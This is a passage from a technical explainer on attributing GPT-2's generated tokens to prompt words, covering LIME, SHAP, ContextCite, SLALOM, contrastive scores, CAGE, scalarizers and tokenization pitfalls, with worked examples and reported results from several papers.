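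If each word added 1 regardless of the other, the slopes would still be 1, but $R^2$ would also be 1. An $R^2$ below 1 therefore shows that the scores in the two games miss something, but not what they miss. The intercept shows the direction of the interaction, since it is below the true base value of 0 when the words work only together and above it when they can replace each other. In a longer prompt, the intercept combines the interactions of all the words, so to examine one pair a user would have to compare the surrogate's errors on prompts that keep both words, one of them, or neither.

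LIME's default weights change these results. When the fit uses each of the four versions once, "hot" and "dog" get slopes of 1.998 each, and "Moscow" and "Kremlin" get 0.002 each. These slopes nearly equal the losses from removing one word, because the version with neither word gets almost no weight. The weighted $R^2$ is 0.999 for "hot dog" but 0.0015 for the other pair, even though the typical weighted error is 0.03 in both. The surrogate for "Moscow" and "Kremlin" predicts about 2 for every version. That is nearly right for the three versions that carry nearly all the weight, but their scores barely differ, so there is almost no variation to explain. A user should therefore report the typical error in log odds as well as $R^2$.

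Ribeiro and colleagues warned that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggested estimating the linear surrogate's fit on the samples and showing it to the user. It is better to measure the fit on masked prompts that the regression has not seen, especially if there are few samples, because a surrogate with many coefficients can match its training data by chance.

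### Kernel width, samples and seeds

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's coefficients for text converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows, and derived a formula for those values. They used models that take word counts as input and left out the step that selects $K$ words. The formula should still carry over to GPT-2 because, for a fixed prompt and target, the log odds depend only on which tokens are masked.

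The formula shows how much the scores depend on the kernel width. If each of the two pairs appears in a long prompt whose other words have no effect, all four words still score about 1 with a very wide kernel. At the default width, "hot" and "dog" score about 1.26 each, and "Moscow" and "Kremlin" about 0.74. As the kernel gets narrower, the scores for "hot" and "dog" approach 2, and those for "Moscow" and "Kremlin" approach 0. Each width describes a word's effect over a different range of masked prompts, so the scores can differ without any of them being wrong.

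A coefficient can change sign as the width changes. In an example from Mardaoui and Garreau, the word "came" has a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width and find the default unsatisfactory in many respects. If a conclusion depends on the sign of a word's score, the user should at least repeat the fit at several widths.

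Drawing too few samples is a more ordinary source of error. Mardaoui and Garreau's guarantee requires a number of samples that grows with $d^9 e^{10/\nu^2}$, where $d$ is the number of distinct words and $\nu$ is the kernel width. At the default width, the exponential alone is about $10^{69}$, so the guarantee is no help in choosing a practical sample size. LIME did far better in their experiments. They ran it 100 times with default settings on a restaurant review with 35 distinct words, and the coefficients agreed well with the theory. But the model was a simple rule about which words were present, and they had similar success with a linear model. These results may not carry over to GPT-2, which is neither.

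They also showed that LIME's coefficients for the sum of two models are the sums of its coefficients for each model. LIME's scores, like SHAP's, therefore add across output tokens, though this can fail if the program selects a different set of $K$ words for each token.

LIME samples at random, so two runs on the same prompt can give different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the sample weights to make LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Green LIME* (2025) describes instability between runs as the most frequent criticism of the method. Setting a random seed makes the result repeatable but doesn't reduce the sampling error. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) adds that a user who sees unstable scores can't tell whether the explanation method or the model is the cause.

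Short prompts don't require random sampling. Eight tokens allow only 256 versions of the prompt, so 5,000 random draws mostly repeat the same ones. A program can instead run GPT-2 once on each version and give each result the weight it would have had on average under random sampling.

With longer prompts, the obvious test is to run LIME $R$ times with different seeds and compare the rankings. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) does this for images of documents, using Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. If $\xi^{(a)}$ is the list of scores from run $a$, the consistency is the average over all pairs of runs:

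$$\frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{a<b}\rho\big(\xi^{(a)},\xi^{(b)}\big)$$

This average can be too pessimistic for a prompt like the one about Russians, where one token has a large effect and the other seven have almost none. The seven could change order in every run even if "Russian" always came first. The spread of each token's score across runs would be more informative for such a prompt.

Most published evidence on LIME's stability comes from classifiers. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) reports that earlier experiments on text may have underestimated LIME's stability. Those experiments change a text slightly and look for a large change in the explanation, but some of that change would occur even between two runs on the same text. *LIME-LLM* (2026) claims that using fluent replacements instead of random masks makes explanations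 more stable. Neither result shows how stable the scores are for a particular GPT-2 prompt. A user can check this by running LIME several times with different seeds.

### ContextCite

*CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) builds on LIME to explain generated text, and usually scores whole sentences. It applies to a model that answers a question from a given context, such as a news article. For each sample, the program keeps or deletes each sentence of the context with equal probability, then uses teacher forcing to compute the log odds of one statement from the original answer. It then fits a linear surrogate to these log odds with Lasso, giving all samples the same weight.

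The method needs few samples. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 masked versions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Lasso can estimate 98 coefficients from so few samples if most of them are zero, because the number of samples it needs then grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences and only with the logarithm of the total. Ordinary least squares would need at least 98 samples. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked the assumption that few sentences matter by deleting sentences one at a time, and usually only a few changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more. In the Antarctica example two sentences mattered, and removing both had nearly the same effect as the sum of their separate effects.

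The ContextCite paper tested the method on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets for question answering and summarization. The two measures were the fall in a statement's log probability after deleting the highest-scoring sentences, and the rank correlation between the surrogate's predictions and the model's probabilities on random deletions. With 32 samples, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention weights, gradients, text similarity or deleting one sentence at a time, and more samples improved it further. On the much larger Llama-3-70B, it also beat the baselines that were tested. ContextCite weights all samples equally, which identified more influential sentences than Kernel SHAP's weighting did, especially when samples were few.

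*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), another survey, says that simple surrogates can hardly imitate state-of-the-art models. ContextCite's results suggest that this is too pessimistic for LIME, where the surrogate has to imitate the model only on shortened versions of one prompt.

In another test, the context included a planted sentence that made the model give an unwanted answer. ContextCite gave this sentence the highest score in more than 95% of cases. This is good evidence because the true cause was known, but the case was easy because a single sentence overrode everything else.

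On Llama-3-8B, ContextCite's predictions correlated less well with the model's probabilities when the features were single words than when they were sentences, though the method still matched or beat the others. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on one another more than sentences do. They did not test GPT-2, but both explanations would apply to a typical GPT-2 prompt, which is short and has tokens as its features.

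They also expect a linear surrogate to fail when several sentences contain the same information, as "Moscow" and "Kremlin" do in the second game. They recommend testing the surrogate on a few masked contexts held out of the fit. Even if the surrogate fits well, a statement may get no source in the context. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old.", this can happen to the second sentence because it follows from the first, which teacher forcing keeps in place.

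### Can a transformer be additive at all?

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that transformers, the attention-based networks that include GPT-2, are structurally unable to behave like the additive surrogates of LIME and SHAP.

Leemann and colleagues' proof uses a text that repeats one word. An attention step computes a weighted average of vectors from the tokens available to it, with weights that add up to one, so the average of identical vectors is the same however many there are. Without information about position, a transformer therefore gives the same output for "perfect" and for "perfect perfect perfect". If "perfect" had a weight of 1.5 in an additive model, the output would rise from 1.5 to 4.5. An additive model therefore can't match the transformer on all texts unless the output is constant or depends only on the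 first token. They extend the proof to several layers and to word weights that vary with position.

GPT-2 has information about position, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to it. Leemann and colleagues reply that the network would have to undo the averaging for every possible sequence, which they consider impossible for a network of reasonable size. They also tested unmodified models on texts generated from an invented ten-word vocabulary. Each word had a fixed weight, and each text's label followed the sum of its words' weights. After training on these texts, GPT-2 and two other transformers gave almost the same output no matter how often the word "perfect" appeared, but a simple fully connected network learned the rule reasonably well.

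They then computed SHAP values for the repeated word, whose true weight was 1.5. The values for GPT-2 were too high in short texts and too low in long ones. This is a problem for a scientist who hopes to learn about the data from the model, but it doesn't show that SHAP misdescribed GPT-2. The scores reflected the model's failure to learn the rule. If its output stays the same however many copies of the word there are, each copy's share has to shrink as the text gets longer.

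LIME can also be defended as a purely local method, because it fits only one prompt and its masked versions, and a function that isn't additive over all texts can still be nearly additive over those. In a text of 100 equally important tokens, deleting one changes each remaining token's weight only from 1/100 to 1/99, so the effects of a few deletions nearly add up. The proof also compares texts of different lengths. If each masked token is replaced by a single token, the length stays the same and an equally weighted average is exactly additive. ContextCite's surrogates were often accurate on large transformers even with half the sentences missing.

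These replies show that the theorem doesn't rule out a good local fit. They don't show that a particular fit is good, and one deletion changes a short prompt much more than it changes a 100-token text.

Leemann and colleagues propose a different surrogate, SLALOM (Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model), which gives each token two numbers. The value $v$ is the output that the token would produce alone, and the importance $s$ determines how much it counts beside other tokens:

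$$F(t)=\sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

Suppose "great" has a value of 4 and an importance of 2, while "the" has a value of 1 and an importance of 0. Together they give 0.88 × 4 + 0.12 × 1 = 3.64, whereas adding their separate outputs would give 5. Repeating "great" leaves the output at 4.

The SLALOM paper compared the methods by removing up to ten random tokens from a text and predicting the change in the output. The more accurate of SLALOM's two versions had up to 70% less squared error than the next-best method. LIME, Kernel SHAP and the other linear methods performed about equally. Part of SLALOM's advantage may come from its training samples. The more accurate version learns from texts with only a limited number of tokens removed, much like the test texts, while LIME's usual sampler also produces texts with almost nothing left. The tests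 used GPT-2 as a sentiment classifier, not a text generator. SLALOM's formula could be applied to the log odds of a next token, but the 70% reduction in error may not hold there.

SLALOM also handles only one of the two games. If "Moscow" and "Kremlin" both have a value of 2, their average is correctly 2 whether one or both are present. But "hot" and "dog" each have no effect alone, so both need a value of 0, and their average is then 0 instead of the 2 they produce together. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't cover the meaning of phrases.

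## Choosing what to explain in generated text

SHAP and LIME explain whatever number the user defines as the target, so two people who score the same prompt and output can get different feature rankings if they choose different targets. Five targets are common for GPT-2. In the table, $p_i(S)$ is the probability that GPT-2 assigns to token $i$ as the next token when only the features in $S$ are left, and $D$ is again the full set of features.

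| Target | $v(S)$ | Question |
|---|---|---|
| One next token | $\ln\frac{p_i(S)}{1-p_i(S)}$ | Which words made this token likely? |
| The top $k$ next tokens | The same, separately for each of the $k$ tokens | Which words favoured each candidate? |
| A whole output $y_1, \dots, y_m$ | $\sum_t \ln p(y_t \mid X_S, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$ | Which words made this exact text likely? |
| The whole next-token distribution | $-\sum_i p_i(D)\ln\frac{p_i(D)}{p_i(S)}$ | Which words changed the prediction at all? |
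| The difference between tokens $c$ and $f$ | $\ln p_c(S)-\ln p_f(S)$ | Why this token and not that one? |

Explaining the top $k$ tokens takes no more runs of GPT-2 than explaining one, because each run returns probabilities for the entire vocabulary.

Summing over a whole output gives each prompt word a single score, but it can hide opposite effects on different output tokens. In the vodka example, "Russian" raised the log odds of "vodka" and lowered those of "love". Tokens whose probability changes a lot under masking also dominate the sum. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) divide the sum by the number of output tokens in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. This makes long and short outputs easier to compare and leaves the ranking of the prompt's words unchanged.

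The target for the whole distribution is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is the average fall in every token's log probability when words are masked, weighted by how likely the token was with the full prompt. The target is zero for the full prompt and negative for any masked prompt that changes the prediction. A high score shows that a word matters to the prediction, but not which tokens it favours. Context length probing, one of the methods compared in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025), uses this divergence.

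### Why a place, and why a cave?

In SHAP's unicorn notebook, which uses the top-$k$ target, the prompt raises the log odds of "cave" by 9.659, from −12.574 to −2.915. The 15 tokens divide this gain very unevenly:

| Tokens | Score for "cave" |
|---|---|
| the last "a" | 4.799 |
| "in" | 2.870 |
| "living" | 1.266 |
| "unic" and "orns" | 1.204 |
| the other ten together | −0.481 |

The words "living in a" account for 93% of the gain. On average across the orders in which tokens are restored, the last "a" multiplies the odds of "cave" by about 121, while the two tokens of "unicorns" together multiply them by about 3.3.

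The words "living in a" make a place of some kind likely, so they would raise the probability of "forest" or "barn" as well as "cave". The score for "a" therefore doesn't explain why GPT-2 put the unicorns in a cave in particular. This reading fits the other candidates in the notebook's top 100, which include "forest", "desert", "zoo", "swamp" and "laboratory", along with adjectives such as "small" and "remote" that could lead up to a place. The baseline is a bare ellipsis, which almost any token could follow, so much of the gain from −12.574 probably comes from making a place likely at all.

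The two questions can be separated exactly if the target is the log probability, which for "cave" is nearly the same as the log odds. Let $C$ be a set of tokens that includes "cave", such as all nouns of place in the vocabulary, and let $p_C$ be their total probability. Then

$$\ln p_{\text{cave}} = \ln p_C + \ln\frac{p_{\text{cave}}}{p_C}$$

The first term covers why the next word is a noun of place, and the second covers why that place is a cave. Shapley values are additive, so each word's score for "cave" is the sum of its scores for the two terms, and both can be computed from the same runs of GPT-2. The last "a" would presumably get most of its 4.799 from the first term, and "unicorns" might rank much higher in the second, but the published score for "cave" doesn't separate the two.

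### Contrastive attribution

In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) avoid defining a set of tokens by naming just one alternative, which they call the foil. In their example, GPT-2 continues the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attributions usually score the last token highest, here "from", because it rules out everything except verbs ending in "-ing". When the foil is "crying", "dog" stands out because dogs don't typically cry. When the foil is "walking", "stop" stands out because people more often want to stop something unpleasant.

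For a method that removes one token at a time, the contrastive score of token $x_i$ is

$$\big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i})\big) - \big(q(y_f \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x_{\neg i})\big)$$

Here $q$ is the model's output for a token, for example its logit, $y_t$ is the token to explain, $y_f$ is the foil, and $x_{\neg i}$ is the prompt with the vector of $x_i$ set to zero. A prompt word that raises $q$ equally for both tokens scores zero. The difference between the two tokens' log probabilities equals the difference between their logits, because the softmax divides by the same sum for both, so the logits of other tokens don't affect the score. If a prompt word makes "cave" more likely only by lowering the logit of "desert", it scores zero in a contrast between "cave" and "forest".

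SHAP users can get contrastive scores by subtraction. The notebook has already scored all 100 candidates, so a word's score for "cave" minus its score for "forest" is its Shapley value for the difference in log odds. The choice of foil depends on the user's question. "Forest" would help explain why GPT-2 produced one place rather than another, and "small" would help explain why it produced a noun without an adjective first. "Caves" would probably give the last "a" a high score again, since "a" rules out a plural.

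Yin and Neubig tested the idea on the largest GPT-2 with BLiMP, a collection of pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. In one pair, the grammatical sentence is "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the ungrammatical one ends in "herself". The word "teenagers" decides between them, so a good explanation should rank it highly. They used 12 of BLiMP's 67 sets, covering five grammatical phenomena, and extracted the deciding words with hand-written rules. For each sentence they divided 1 by the rank of the highest-ranked deciding word, then averaged the results, so a perfect score is 1.

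| Method on GPT-2 | Ordinary | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one token | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Gradient × input | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Random scores | 0.58 | – |

The two gradient methods use the model's weights to estimate how much the output changes when a token's vector changes slightly. Contrast improved all three methods slightly, and two of the ordinary versions were no better than random. On a different measure, the total score of the deciding words, contrast made gradient × input worse (0.15 instead of 0.25). The gain in rank tended to be larger in the sets where the deciding word was further from the end of the prompt. This fits the idea that the ordinary methods score the last few tokens too highly.

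The test also assumes that GPT-2 relied on the word that determines which sentence is grammatical. Contrast improved every method on every measure when GPT-2 gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability, but the results were mixed when it favored the ungrammatical one, possibly because it hadn't used the deciding word.

Yin and Neubig then asked ten graduate students in machine learning to predict which of two words GPT-2 gave a higher probability, with and without an explanation. The 4,000 answers covered 20 pairs of easily confused words, and GPT-2 was right in half of the examples.

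| Explanation | Correct predictions | Correct when GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| The same, contrastive | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Removing one token | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| The same, contrastive | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Yin and Neubig report that contrast improved the students' accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but the gain was only about 1.5 percentage points. When GPT-2 was wrong, which is when an explanation would be most valuable, the students did barely better than chance. The students found contrastive explanations by token removal useful far more often than ordinary ones, and this difference was much larger than the gain in accuracy.

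The exact foil may matter less than the kind of contrast, because foils that test the same grammatical distinction tend to give similar scores. Yin and Neubig computed 800 million contrastive explanations, with 10,000 foils for each target word, and grouped the foils whose explanations were similar. When the target was "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "hers" and "herself". When it was the singular noun "page", one group consisted of plural nouns. They also found that when GPT-2 produced a pronoun of the wrong gender, names and pronouns of that gender elsewhere in the text had often influenced it.

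### When the output is a random sample

GPT-2 gives "cave" a probability of about 5%, so sampling the next token produces it in roughly one run out of twenty. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) points out that a different random seed can produce a different token and so an entirely different explanation. The seed doesn't change the exact scores for "cave", but it determines whether "cave" appears in the text, and so whether anyone thinks of explaining it.

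Amara and colleagues call for methods that explain the distribution over the most likely tokens instead of a single draw. For one next token, GPT-2 users can already do this by averaging the scores of all candidates, weighted by their probabilities. If the scores explain log probabilities, additivity makes this average equal to the Shapley value for

$$\sum_i p_i(D)\ln p_i(S)$$

which differs from the whole-distribution target in the table only by a constant. The averaged scores don't depend on the seed, but they lose detail. If "unicorns" moves probability from "house" to "forest", its positive score for one partly cancels its negative score for the other.

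The same identity holds for longer texts, although nobody can list all the texts that GPT-2 might write. A user can sample, say, 20 continuations of the full prompt, explain the log probability of each with teacher forcing, and average the scores. This takes about 20 times as much computation as explaining one continuation, but it also shows how much the scores vary between continuations, and therefore how representative the scores for a single one are.

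In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) take a different approach that requires only the generated text. Their Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis, which they posted in December 2025, replaces a prompt token with one of its nearest neighbours, meaning tokens with similar vectors. It then samples many outputs from the original prompt and many from the altered one, and turns each output into a vector that represents its meaning. The token's score is the energy distance between the two sets of outputs:

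$$E = 2A - B - C$$

$A$ is the average distance between an output of the original prompt and an output of the altered one. $B$ and $C$ are the average distances between two outputs of the same prompt. If the replacement makes no difference, all three are about equal and the score is near zero, even if the individual texts vary a lot. The program repeats this for several neighbours and averages the results. It also computes a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the replacement had no effect.

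The method handles randomness properly, but there is little evidence yet that its rankings are right. Rauba and colleagues give illustrative examples and check their design choices, but they don't test the rankings against known causes. They compared the method's rankings across seven language models and found rank correlations from −0.07 to 0.44, with 0.14 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They interpret the low agreement as a sign that the method detects real differences between models, though noise would also produce it. In their medical example, none of the five highest-ranked words had a statistically significant effect, and a ranking of effects that small could easily differ from model to model. Their own tests show that the correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fluctuates when the number of samples is low.

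The scores are also never contrastive, because they measure how far the outputs moved but not in which direction. Since the program changes one token at a time, it would miss a word that has a substitute elsewhere in the prompt, such as "Moscow" in a prompt that also contains "Kremlin".

### Influence through earlier output

Teacher forcing holds the earlier output fixed, so a prompt word gets no credit for a later token that it influenced only through earlier output tokens. ContextCite can therefore fail to find a source for "He is 34 years old" when it follows "He was born in 1990" in the output.

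Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), is meant to restore the missing credit. For each generated token, it scores the influence of every earlier token, whether from the prompt or the generated text. Any existing attribution method can supply these scores. CAGE then sets negative scores to zero, scales the rest to sum to 1 for each generated token, and traces the influence back to the prompt.

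Suppose the context for the example above has one sentence with the man's birth year and one about his job, and that the scaled scores are these invented numbers:

| Generated sentence | Birth-year sentence | Job sentence | "He was born in 1990." |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He was born in 1990." | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| "He is 34 years old." | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Counting only direct influence, the statement about his age appears to come from the job sentence. CAGE adds the path through the first generated sentence. The birth-year sentence now gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the job sentence gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. For longer outputs, let $A$ be the table of scaled scores, with one row and one column for each token. The total influence is then

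$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. $A^2$ contains the paths through one intermediate token, $A^3$ those through two, and so on. The sum ends after finitely many terms because later tokens can't influence earlier ones.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, not on GPT-2. They combined it with five attribution methods, including Zhao and Shan's ReAGent, and compared each combination with adding up the same method's direct scores. One test used arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences inserted. They measured the proportion of relevant sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the score. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. The largest gain, 134%, was for ReAGent on the smaller Qwen model, where the proportion rose from 0.196 to 0.458, still less than half.

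They also deleted prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons that the main paper reports for this test. The average improvement was 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on the other two datasets, though some individual differences were tiny. This consistency is good evidence that direct scores leave out something important when a model works through several steps.

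Since CAGE discards negative scores, it would ignore that "Russian" makes "love" less likely. Walker and Ewetz report that keeping negative scores made the results substantially worse, because positive and negative influences cancel as they pass along the paths. Scaling also hides the size of an effect, because a generated token that hardly depends on anything before it still passes on a total influence of 1, just like one that depends heavily on the prompt. Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as a structured abstraction and don't claim that it reproduces the model's internal computation. For a single next token such as "cave", there are no earlier generated tokens, so CAGE has no paths to add.

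### Turning text into a number

Another way to include the influence of earlier output is to have the model generate a new text for every masked prompt. If masking the birth year changes the first sentence, the second can change with it. But the user then needs a numerical measure of how much the new text differs from the original. Users of commercial models that return no probabilities also need such a measure.

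Monteiro Paes and colleagues call a function that produces this number a scalarizer. Their framework, MExGen, combines a scalarizer with a method similar to LIME or SHAP. One scalarizer, Log Prob, is the average log probability of the original output under teacher forcing. The other five need only the new text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the resulting rankings of context passages on DistilBART, a small model that summarized news articles. The last column gives the average rank correlation between each scalarizer's scores and those from Log Prob.

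| Scalarizer | How it compares the new text with the original | Correlation with Log Prob |
|---|---|---|
| Sim | Similarity of two vectors that represent the meaning of each text | 0.58 |
| BERT | Similarity of the texts' individual tokens, using vectors from the language model BERT | 0.58 |
| Log NLI | Log odds, from a model trained on logical inference, that the original implies the new text | 0.55 |
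| SUMM | Probability that a summarization model writes the original when given the new text | 0.46 |
| BART | The same with another language model | 0.43 |

The text-only scalarizers agree only moderately with Log Prob. On a question-answering task with another model, all five correlations were between 0.44 and 0.47. Some disagreement is expected because the measures capture different things. In a diagram of the method, the original answer to a question about Beyoncé's birthplace is "She was born and raised in Houston". Masking part of the context changes the answer to "She was born in Houston", which answers the question equally well but scores only 0.4 out of 1 in the diagram. A passage can therefore get a high attribution score just for affecting the answer's wording.

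Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the scalarizers by removing the highest-scoring parts of the context and measuring how much the output changed. Each scalarizer generally did best when it was also used to measure the change. Log Prob did well whichever scalarizer they used for measuring, so they recommend it when probabilities are available. Without probabilities, BERT came closest to matching it. SUMM, which the SHAP library uses for models that return only text, was a poorer substitute.

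In the same removal test, MExGen scored higher than SHAP's Partition method on seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, for example 13.6 against 9.4 for DistilBART on one set of news articles and 56.4 against 38.5 for Llama 3 on question answering. Partition SHAP led on the eighth, 33.2 to 32.1. These results don't isolate the effect of the scalarizer, because both methods used the same kind of target in each comparison but divided the context differently. MExGen also scored higher than the rankings two models gave when asked to rank the parts of their own context. The margin was large for Granite-3.3 with Log Prob (18.9 against 9.5) but small for the much larger DeepSeek-V3 on one dataset (14.1 against 13.5).

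In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners at a technology company, 57% thought that the BERT scalarizer explained DistilBART's summaries more faithfully, and 35% chose Log Prob. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that in some cases users may lose nothing by having access only to text. The survey doesn't support this very well, because it drew on only ten articles and participants could judge only whether an explanation looked right. Participants also rated MExGen's LIME variant as more faithful than its SHAP variant, although the two performed about equally in the removal tests.

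Text-only scalarizers are probably less suitable for GPT-2's usual output than for summaries and answers, which stay close to a given context. When GPT-2 continues a story, almost any change to the prompt can lead to a different story. Most masked prompts would then get similarly low scores, and sampling would add noise unless the user averaged over several texts. Log Prob is the better default because GPT-2's probabilities are available. Free generation is a useful check when the prompt may have affected later output words through earlier ones.

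## Choosing the features of a text

After choosing a target, the user decides which parts of the prompt to score. SHAP's text masker uses tokens, but words, phrases, sentences and the slots of a template can also serve as features. The table compares these options on the unicorn prompt, "In a shocking finding, scientists discovered a herd of unicorns living in a".

| Feature | Number in the prompt | Possible selections | What a score measures | What remains after a removal |
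|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 15 | 32,768 | The effect of one unit of GPT-2's vocabulary | Broken grammar, sometimes half a word |
| Word | 13 | 8,192 | The effect of one word in its place | Whole words, often with broken grammar |
| Phrase | 5 | 32 | The effect of a unit of meaning | Sometimes a readable text |
| Sentence | 1 | 2 | The effect of a whole statement | Usually natural text, if the prompt has other sentences |
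| Template slot | 2 | 4 | The effect of one value instead of its replacement | Natural text, if the replacements fit |

The word count includes the comma after "finding". The five phrases are "In a shocking finding,", "scientists", "discovered", "a herd of unicorns" and "living in a". The two slots hold "scientists" and "unicorns".

Larger features need fewer runs of the model and usually leave more natural text. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* makes both points about classifiers based on BERT. Removing single words produces texts unlike those the classifier was built for and creates too many combinations to explore in limited time. Using sentences greatly reduces both problems, but a sentence's score doesn't show which of its words mattered. If the whole prompt is one sentence, as GPT-2 prompts often are, its score is $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$.

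With a template, the words outside the slots stay in every version and never receive a score. In SHAP's notebook, the words "living in a" account for 93% of the gain for "cave". If only "scientists" and "unicorns" are slots, the effect of those words becomes part of the base value. This suits a user asking why GPT-2 generated "cave" rather than another place, but not one asking why it generated a place at all.

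The user also has to decide whether to treat a repeated word as one feature or several. SHAP treats the three "a" tokens in the prompt as separate features, and their scores for "cave" are 0.138, −0.176 and 4.799. LIME's text software treats them as one feature, so a user couldn't tell that only the last one matters.

### Word pieces and spaces

In SHAP's notebook, the two pieces of "unicorns" get separate scores for "cave", 0.463 for "unic" and 0.741 for "orns", but neither number means much alone. Other splits are more misleading. In an example from Amara and colleagues, a tokenizer may split "grandpa" into "grand" and "pa", so removing "pa" leaves a different English word. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a library that can score tokens, words or sentences. It scores words by default because pieces of words are difficult to interpret.

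A less visible problem is that removing a space can change the next word's token, because GPT-2's tokenizer treats a space as part of the token that follows it. In the example from Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.tokenization_gpt2*, "Hello" is token 15496 at the start of a text and token 18435 after a space. If a program deletes "I" and the space after it from "I know many people", "know" becomes a different token, even though the user didn't change that word.

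A space at the end of a prompt can degrade a model's output. *Practical consequences of tokenization details* (2025) quotes an experiment in which open models played chess much worse when the prompt ended in "2. " than when it ended in "2." and the model supplied the space itself. The likely reason is that the extra space changed the tokens. The same thing could happen if a program deletes the last "a" of the unicorn prompt but leaves the space before it. GPT-2's usual token for "cave" already begins with a space, so its probability could fall sharply because of the leftover space rather than the missing "a".

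The remaining text may also split into different tokens, because SHAP's masker by default returns each masked prompt as a string, which the tokenizer has to split again. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer splits "re-sort" into "re", "-" and "sort". Deleting the hyphen produces "resort", which is probably a single token with an unrelated meaning, so removing one feature also removes the other two.

SHAP's ellipsis prevents this accident because GPT-2's tokenizer doesn't merge letters with punctuation. However, the tokenizer can merge adjacent punctuation marks. Masking "Russian" in "I know many people who are Russian." puts the ellipsis next to the full stop, and the tokenizer may turn the four dots into one token. The full stop is then no longer a separate token, although the masked text was supposed to keep it.

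The masker can return token IDs instead of a string, which keeps the unmasked tokens unchanged. But GPT-2 may then receive a sequence that its tokenizer would never produce from ordinary text, such as "re" followed directly by "sort". Both settings have drawbacks, so printing the tokens of a few masked prompts is useful before trusting the scores.

### Why two pieces need not add up to a word

Adding up the Shapley values of a word's tokens can give a different result from treating the word as one feature. Suppose the log odds of "cave" rise by 3 only when "unic", "orns" and "herd" are all present. If the three tokens are separate features, each gets a score of 1, so "unicorns" gets a total of 2. If "unicorns" is one feature, it and "herd" get 1.5 each.

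| Features | Score of "unicorns" | Score of "herd" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tokens | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Two words | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

As in the "hot dog" game, features that only work together share the effect equally, so each of the three tokens scores 1 if the features are tokens, and each of the two words scores 1.5 if they are words. Splitting the word into two tokens makes it look twice as important as "herd", with a total of 2 against 1, although the prompt and the model's behaviour are the same. It also lowers the score of "herd" from 1.5 to 1, even though "herd" is still one token.

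The pieces' scores are guaranteed to add up to the word's own score only if the interaction between the pieces is the same whatever else the prompt contains. Here the interaction is 0 without "herd" and 3 with it. With real words, the interaction probably often varies too, because the effect of "unicorns" on the next token depends on the words around it. Partition SHAP avoids the mismatch if its tree pairs the two pieces.

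Amara and colleagues suggest either averaging the scores of a word's pieces or treating the word as a single player. In the invented game, the average is 1, which is as far from 1.5 as the sum is. Averaging also means that the scores no longer add up to the total effect. Treating the word as a single player works better for SHAP and LIME because it never produces half a word and takes fewer runs.

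Gradient methods can't group features this way, because they score every token's vector, so any grouping has to come afterwards. Interpreto's *API* offers five ways to combine the scores (mean, maximum, minimum, sum and signed maximum). SHAP's scores for "unic" and "orns" have a sum of 1.204, just below "living" at 1.266, but a minimum of 0.463, just below "of" at 0.474. A ranking of words therefore depends on a setting that a reader of the coloured text may never see. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (2024) describes a tool that groups token scores into words, sentences or paragraphs while the user explores a prompt. This makes long prompts easier to inspect, but a sentence's score summarizes its tokens' scores and doesn't measure how the output would change without the sentence.

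### Dave, Florida and golf

Some features are separate words but belong together. Miglani and colleagues turn the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include" into a template with five slots, for the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun. One set of replacements is "Sarah", "Seattle", "WA", "doctor" and "Her".

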